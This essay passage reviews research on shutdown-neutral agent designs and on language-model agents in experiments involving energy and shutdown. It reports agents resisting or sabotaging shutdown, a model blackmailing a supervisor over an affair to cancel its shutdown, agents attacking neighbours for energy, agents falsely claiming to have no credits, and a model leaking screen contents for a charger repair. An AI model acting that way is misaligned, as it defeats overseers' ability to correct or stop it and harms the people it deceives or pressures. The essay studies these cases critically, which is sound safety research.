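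Thornley proposes a different design, meant to work even if the agent has bad goals. The agent must satisfy a condition called "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is the agent's whole sequence of states and actions, and its length is measured by when the agent shuts down. Preference here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it over the other, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

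Under POST, a robot prefers six cans in a ten-step life to three. But it has no preference between six cans in ten steps and eight cans in 20, even if the eight is raised to nine or 900. No single scale of value could represent these preferences, because eight and nine cans in 20 steps would both have to be exactly as good as six in ten, yet nine would have to be better than eight. Thornley compares this to having no preference between pistachio ice cream and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, while preferring mint with chips to plain mint.

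The reason for accepting such odd preferences is that ordinary ones make the agent's neutrality about shutdown fragile. An agent that can compare long and short lives on one scale will neither resist nor seek shutdown only if it values the two exactly equally, and any small improvement to one of them will give it a reason to do one or the other.

Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, makes an agent act roughly as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down.

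| | Cans if shutdown comes early | Cans if shutdown comes late | Chance of a late shutdown | Average cans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 2 | 6 | 50% | 4.0 |
| Delay the shutdown | 1 | 5 | 90% | 4.6 |

A robot that maximises its average number of cans will delay the shutdown. A neutral robot compares only outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. If it delays, it collects one fewer can whether shutdown comes early or late, so it leaves the switch alone. Neutrality prevents the delay just as well if the robot makes paperclips, or anything else its designers didn't want.

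Whether a neutral robot recharges seems to depend on what counts as the end of its life. If a flat battery leaves it idle until someone switches it off, recharging lets it collect more cans in a life of the same length, so it will recharge. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, recharging gives it a longer life, and it will have no preference between recharging and running flat. Designers who want a robot that maintains itself but doesn't resist being switched off would therefore have to distinguish a flat battery from shutdown from the start.

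To train agents this way, the researchers reduce the reward each time an agent repeats a length it has already chosen in the same setting, and they prevent it from remembering its earlier choices. The agent then does best by choosing lengths at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* reported success with simple agents in small grid worlds. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the test to neural networks in grid worlds and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

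The researchers trained the language models on choices between definite outcomes, such as a good short run and a good long one. They then gave the models 500 choices like the one in the table, where delaying shutdown raised the average score but lowered the score for each run length. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the training cut Qwen's average probability of choosing to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which this was the most likely choice fell from 59 per cent to about 1 per cent for Qwen, and from 53 per cent to zero for Llama.

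This is encouraging because the test differed from the training, but a fully neutral model would have a probability of zero. Llama's training also generalised too broadly, making it less likely to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score for every length. And the models only chose from a short list of written options, which is much easier to train than the behaviour of an agent carrying out tasks.

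Some of the limits come from the proposal itself. A neutral agent won't sacrifice anything to delay its shutdown, but it may delay it if it can do so without losing anything, and it will if the same action improves its work. Qwen behaved much like this, becoming nearly indifferent when it could influence shutdown without losing anything. A reply posted with the paper concedes that POST by itself also doesn't stop an agent from creating other agents, if that helps however long the agent lasts. The reply adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to create others in secret.

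Thorstad objects that the proposal sacrifices too much performance. In one of his examples, an agent has two steps to collect coins but can press a button to get three more steps. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, even if the extra steps would bring in a thousand coins. There is no upper limit on the number of coins it could lose this way, but if it chooses the short and long runs equally often, it loses at most half of the available coins on average.

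He is right about the drawback, but it arises only in choices that affect the agent's shutdown, and designers want to make those choices themselves. The user can grant the extra steps if they are worth a thousand coins. The drawback would be more serious if such choices came up constantly, or if nobody was available to make them.

### Managing the need for charge

Fourie argues that we should manage instrumental goals as features of advanced AI systems rather than treat them as failures that a technical fix could remove. He bases this on Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, which holds that a given end makes certain conditions necessary. The people who design, train and use a machine give it its ends, and those ends have requirements. Other tendencies may arise by accident, when training, users and surroundings interact in ways nobody planned.

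This fits upkeep very well. A parcel robot needs charge as long as it has parcels to deliver, so its owners provide a charger and decide when the robot may use it. They could also limit its reserves, for example by working out that six units are enough and refusing to supply a seventh.

Control over others is different, because most jobs don't require it. A robot that delivers parcels needs a charged battery, but it doesn't need to lock others out of the charger room. If it started locking the door, Fourie's argument would give its owners no reason to tolerate this, and they should try to find out whether the cause was the goal they had set, a rival for the charger or something the robot learned in training.

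## What language-model agents do when energy or shutdown is at stake

The robots in the earlier experiments had to learn about charging from scratch, but a language model's training text already includes descriptions of it. Developers first train the model to predict human writing, which contains a lot about hunger, danger and death. They then train it further, partly with rewards, to follow instructions and complete tasks. The model becomes an agent when a program describes a situation to it in words, carries out the action it writes in reply, and describes the result.

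The description is called a prompt. In most of the experiments below, the prompt explains what energy is for and what happens when it runs out, so it is not very surprising that agents look for energy. We learn more from what they will give up for it and from whether the same model behaves consistently across situations.

### Two hungry agents

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents on a 30-by-30 grid. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and gained 50 by stepping onto an energy source. In the prompt, the researchers told agents that they would die if their energy fell below zero, and that they could share energy with a neighbour or "attack and kill" the neighbour and take its energy. They didn't tell the agents to survive, and in most of the experiments they gave the agents no task.

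The agents foraged anyway, and a single GPT-4.1 agent reached nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps. When GPT-4o-mini agents could use 150 units to reproduce, they did so without any instruction, and their numbers grew exponentially. In another run, limited to 60 agents, those using GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce, while those using GPT-4o went on exploring. The GPT-4.1-mini agents' foraging looks satiable, and the GPT-4o agents' may be too, since an agent can explore without hoarding energy.

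The most widely quoted result comes from a harsher setting, in which two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and the grid held no other energy. An agent that stood still could last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it killed its neighbour at once. A second version added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The last column below comes from a separate experiment, in which the agents had to cross poison to complete a task.

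| Model | Attacked | Attacked, "game" version | Shared energy | Crossed the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

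Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but their percentages are all multiples of one sixth, and their standard deviations fit six trials per condition. So GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when the prompt mentioned a game. If six attacks fell at random among 12 trials, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 8 per cent of the time. A result of no attacks is also weak evidence, because a model that attacked in a quarter of all trials would have about an 18 per cent chance of showing none in six.

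Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's drop in attacks may show that its aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct, because the model stopped attacking once it thought nothing real was at stake. That is possible, but the danger was never described as real in the original prompt, and the rules and the 20 units were the same in both versions. The model could equally have been following whatever kind of story the prompt suggested. The paper is also inconsistent about Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is peaceful only without the game sentence according to the text, but only with it according to the table.

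Preliminary runs with milder wording than "attack and kill" produced similar behaviour, so that wording probably wasn't responsible. But the prompt still listed attacking as one of a few possible actions, and the agents had to describe their "thoughts and feelings" before choosing. Attacks that the prompt hadn't suggested would be better evidence of an instinct.

### Treasure behind poison

In the poison experiment, agents had to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. One version had a safe path. In the other, the prompt included a warning that the agent would have to cross a poison area and would "die soon" if it stepped on it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied every time when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisoned. GPT-4o-mini also complied a third of the time when the path was poisoned, but it complied only half the time when the path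 was safe, so the poison may have had little effect on that model.

The table gives little support to the idea of a common survival drive. If each model had such a drive, stronger in some than in others, we would expect the models that killed to survive to avoid the poison too, but only GPT-4o did both. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half the trials and crossed the poison in all of them, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its last energy but usually refused to cross. With so few trials, some of this could be chance.

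Refusing to cross is also ambiguous, because even an agent that cared only about the treasure would have no reason to enter the poison if it would die before reaching the treasure. The three models that always complied scored 6.7 for progress on the poisoned path and 12.7 to 14 on the safe one. Perhaps they died on the way, though Masumori and Ikegami don't say so. In a cleaner test, the experimenters would promise the agent enough time to collect the treasure before dying, which would put it in the position of the robot with one last letter to deliver.

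### Agents that had to earn their energy

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, did tell their agents to survive. Five agents, each using a different small language model, earned energy by answering exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units. They paid for every token they wrote, a token being a word or part of one. Writing T tokens cost

0.015 × T × √S,

where S was the size of the model, 4 for the three smallest and 9 for the largest. A thousand tokens therefore cost a small model 30 units and the largest 45. An agent that ran out of energy stopped, but another agent could revive it with a donation.

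When each agent's goal was to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models survived all 30 rounds in every run. The largest, Qwen3.5-9B, survived 5.2 rounds on average. It died largely because its thinking used so much energy, about 451 units per round, or roughly 10,000 tokens. The prompt had told it that survival was its main motivation and how much energy each token used. When Hansen and colleagues instead deducted the same small amount of energy per token from every model, all the agents survived, although the larger models still wrote the most.

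Changing the goal had a large effect on survival. When the researchers told the agents to maximise the whole group's energy, the smallest models started to donate theirs. One of them, Gemma4-E4B, spent 29 per cent of its actions on donations and ran out of energy in two of the five runs, which had never happened when it was working for itself. Nearly all the donations went to the two largest models, which earned back only 0.45 and 0.36 units for each unit they spent. The donations therefore put the donors' survival at risk and probably reduced the group's total energy. If they were meant to preserve the group's capacity to earn, as Hansen and colleagues think, they were a mistake.

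The agents rarely harmed each other. In one variant, an agent could spend 10 units to make a job worthless to everyone else. Only Qwen3-8B did so, four times, and only when the agents were competing.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built much larger worlds and ran them for 15 days. Each had ten agents, more than 40 places and over 120 tools, some of which worked only in particular places. Agents died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. According to Emergence AI's own post, *Emergence World*, agents had to take certain actions to gain the energy they needed.

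| World | Alive after 15 days | Standard tools used by at least three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 76.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 56.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 21.4% |
| All four models mixed | 3 of 10 | 82.1% |

The GPT-5-mini agents are the clearest counterexample to a universal survival instinct. Desmarais reports in *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds* that they committed only two crimes, but failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and all died within seven days.

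These agents may not have worked out how to stay alive, since few of the tools came into common use, so we can't conclude that they were indifferent to dying. The Grok agents lasted only four days and still used far more of the tools, so lack of time doesn't fully explain the difference. The Lausanne robots had a similar problem with recharging when their arena had obstacles.

Violence had no clear connection with survival. Desmarais reports more than 680 crimes among the Gemini agents, who all lived, and 183 among the Grok agents, who all died. The Claude agents committed none and all lived, but they were the most dishonest about their needs. Akkil and colleagues compared the agents' messages with the record of their credits, the currency of these worlds. In the Claude world they confirmed 18 cases in which an agent that still had credits claimed to have none and begged others for one to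 avoid shutting down.

In these cases, the threat of shutdown was a way to get resources, which reverses the usual argument. The agents may have wanted a reserve, but nobody tested whether they would stop asking once they had a comfortable one. The figures come from one representative run of each world, using cheaper models rather than each company's best. Akkil and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank the models.

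### A robot that could not dock

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested a case much closer to the charging robot. Language models controlled a small wheeled robot whose job was to deliver butter in an office. They had commands for driving, taking photographs, checking the battery and docking with the charger. The best model completed 40 per cent of the tasks, compared with 95 per cent for people steering the same robot.

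During early development, the charging dock broke while the robot's battery was low. Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model controlling the robot, at first reported the failure calmly and suggested that someone check the dock. After about twenty attempts, it was writing pages of mock error messages, notes from a robot's therapy session and lyrics for a musical about docking.

This episode is weak evidence that the model panicked about shutting down, because docking was the assigned task. The prompts repeatedly told the model to dock the robot, so it would have had the same reason to keep trying with a full battery. The battery reading also stayed at 19 per cent from the first printed reply to the last. The model had failed more than twenty times at the same instruction, and a comic breakdown is a fairly natural way to continue a text like that. Sharrock and colleagues couldn't reproduce the episode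 with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

The incident gave them the idea for a test. They let the battery run low, made the model believe the charger was broken, and offered to repair it in exchange for confidential information on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, though Sharrock and colleagues think it may not have realised the information was confidential. GPT-5 refused to share what was on the screen but revealed where the laptop was.

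This doesn't show that either model gave up a secret for the sake of its battery. No comparison with a full battery or a working charger is reported, so we don't know whether the models would have done the same without any pressure. In the printed exchange, GPT-5 gave the location to someone who had offered to come and close the laptop, which seems reasonable. It also said it would then go to the dock to recharge, an odd plan for a robot that believed its charger was broken. Running the same requests with the battery full and low, and with and without the offer of a repair, would show whether the need for charge made any difference.

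One ordinary task may offer more evidence about unrequested recharging. The user asked the robot only to pass the butter, but it also had to return to its dock at the end to succeed. Four of the six models managed this in two of their five attempts. Under their general instructions, a robot with nothing left to do should put itself in the best position to help in future, and charging is an obvious way to do that. A model that docked for this reason would be recharging as a means to later work. However, the robot could also ask up to ten questions, and someone may have told it to go back to the dock.

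### Rates of resistance to shutdown

In a shutdown test, a person wants the agent to stop, which need not be true when an agent runs out of energy. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a shutdown button. When the model saw someone press the button, it interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten trials are too few to establish whether the physical robot resisted less often, because 3 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. Telling the model to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulation but did not eliminate it.

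Palisade Research had earlier tested thirteen models without robots. While the models were solving maths problems, a message warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the user's instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the instructions added that it should stop even if this interrupted its task, but fell to 2 per cent when they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

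Thorstad gives four reasons for not reading too much into this result: the task could not cause serious harm, this was one study of one task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions can remove the resistance. The third reason needs qualifying, because three models resisted nearly every time when not told to allow shutdown. Grok 4 stood out only because it still resisted when told to allow it.

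The evidence for the fourth reason comes from Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, which describes a similar test of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| What the model was told, or when shutdown came | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
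| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Google DeepMind's researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model only tried to hand in its answers early, so the low first figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in 93 per cent of runs. The researchers also ran the last three conditions on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, with 500 runs each, and found no resistance. With zero failures in 1,000 runs, the true rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent, and with zero in 500, below about 0.6 per cent, though only for this task and wording.

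A small independent replication, a one-week project published by BlueDot, gave similar results. With Palisade Research's instructions, o4-mini resisted shutdown in about 15 per cent of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's own tests. It resisted in none of another 100 runs that used wording based on Google DeepMind's.

Most of these rates are for models released in 2025. In the newer test by Biyani and colleagues mentioned earlier, models mostly stopped when told to. But Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, reported a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. A chatbot's concern for its own survival would not directly explain that. We can't infer a rate for the strongest models of late 2026 from any of these figures, especially since a change of wording was enough to raise Gemini's rate from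 7 to 100 per cent.

### Whether unclear instructions explain it

Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the models were trying to finish their task and didn't know which instruction took priority. The models' written reasoning supported this. When Gemini was warned in advance and still didn't comply, its reasoning would cite a need to finish the task or at least save its progress. The researchers did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought this test was too sensitive to wording to measure it.

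A commenter on their post objected that the instructions had not been very ambiguous. If you told someone taking a maths quiz to let go of the pen if anyone tried to take it, you would be surprised to see them hide it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears a voice announce that picking up a key will end the game may reasonably suspect that the announcement is part of the puzzle. The possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge often came up in Gemini's reasoning when it failed to comply. It appeared in 33 per cent of such runs without an advance warning and 89 per cent of those with one.

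Those percentages don't show that suspicion caused the resistance, because the researchers give no matching figure for the runs in which Gemini complied. If Gemini was just as suspicious in those runs, suspicion wouldn't explain why it resisted in the others.

Another commenter accepted the results but thought "ambiguity" misnamed the cause. The commenter argued that the model infers that shutdown would stop it finishing its task, and resists unless an explicit instruction outweighs that reasoning. An instruction about shutdown would then rule out only one unwanted way of finishing the task, and the model could still find others. The commenter expected such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

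The researcher replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, an agent avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has left the agent with a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher thought the narrow kind was enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that the narrow kind was already the worrying one, because an agent that concludes anew in each task that it should stay on will behave much like one with a lasting drive to preserve itself.

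The researcher seems to be right, on the evidence from this test. When shutdown came after the task, staying on could no longer help with the maths, so those runs resemble the useless-charge test for goal pursuit. All three models stopped in them, which suggests that they treated continued operation as a means rather than a final goal. But Omohundro and Bostrom's argument also predicts this for an agent with a limited task, so the result is stronger evidence against a survival instinct than against instrumental convergence.

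The rest of the disagreement is about control. The researcher was less worried by goals that come from the prompt, because the same prompt can tell the model to put obeying the user first. But when asked, the researcher said a general instruction like that would not have stopped the resistance in this test, because the model didn't know what the user wanted in such a strange situation. The instructions that worked mentioned shutdown explicitly. A designer would therefore need to foresee the unwanted ways a model might pursue its goal, which gets harder as tasks become more varied.

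### Four explanations and their predictions

These experiments suggest four overlapping explanations for behaviour that looks like self-preservation. They make different predictions about when the behaviour will appear and what will remove it.

| Explanation | When the behaviour should appear | What should remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Even without a task, and before any training by reward | Describing the same situation without the language of life and death |
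| Finishing the task | Only when stopping would leave the task undone | Letting the agent finish, or putting shutdown first |
| Training by reward | More often after more training on long tasks, perhaps even when staying on is useless | Further training that rewards stopping |
| Role-play | When resistance suits the character or puzzle that the prompt suggests | Suggesting a different role |

Masumori and Ikegami favour the explanation that the agents imitate human survival strategies found throughout their training text. This would explain why agents with no task foraged, and why some apologised to their neighbours before attacking. But people have also written about sharing their last meal and dying for a cause, so almost any result in the grid world would fit. Imitation also doesn't explain why GPT-4o attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared, since both learned from vast amounts of human writing.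 Later training presumably accounts for part of the difference.

Researchers could test more directly whether the language of starvation causes the attacks. They could run the grid world on a model that has had no training by reward, first with the original wording and then with made-up words in place of "energy" and "die", keeping the rules the same. If the attacks disappeared in the second version, the original wording would have caused them. If they remained, the model would more likely be reasoning from the rules.

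The task explanation makes sharper predictions, and the shutdown tests supported it. Resistance disappeared when the model could finish the task first and when the instructions clearly put shutdown ahead of the task. The explanation doesn't cover the two hungry agents, because they had no task. It may also fail to explain an experiment that Thorstad describes, in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post took the research behind this experiment to show that models resist even without a specific goal. If that is right, the task explanation is incomplete.

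Training by reward could explain why a model resists shutdown to finish its task. A model that has earned reward for completing thousands of tasks may well treat a shutdown message as one more obstacle. Reward training counts as a separate explanation only if it predicts something more, such as a habit of staying on that persists after the task is done, like the cached values that kept the recycling robot going to its charger. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini showed no sign of such a habit. The three models that resisted most in Palisade Research's test were also the most capable of the thirteen, which fits the idea that more training produces more resistance. But models from different companies differ in many other ways, so testing one model at several stages of its training would provide much better evidence.

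Role-play explains why small changes in wording matter so much, but the direction of their effect is hard to predict without knowing which role the model thought it was playing. Calling the situation a game seems to have made GPT-4o less aggressive, while suspecting a puzzle may have made Gemini more likely to resist. Even if a robot dog blocks its shutdown only as part of a role, the shutdown still fails, so this explanation is not very reassuring.

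More than one explanation may apply to a single case. A prompt can suggest a role, the model can draw on human writing to play it, and training on tasks can make the model persistent. One commenter proposed an experiment that would separate at least the effect of instructions from that of training. Instead of asking a model to do maths, researchers would train it until it pursued some goal without being asked, and then tell it to shut down. A Google DeepMind researcher expected more resistance in that case. If the model still resisted after a clear instruction that shutdown came first, ambiguity could not explain the resistance, and better wording might not be enough to prevent it.
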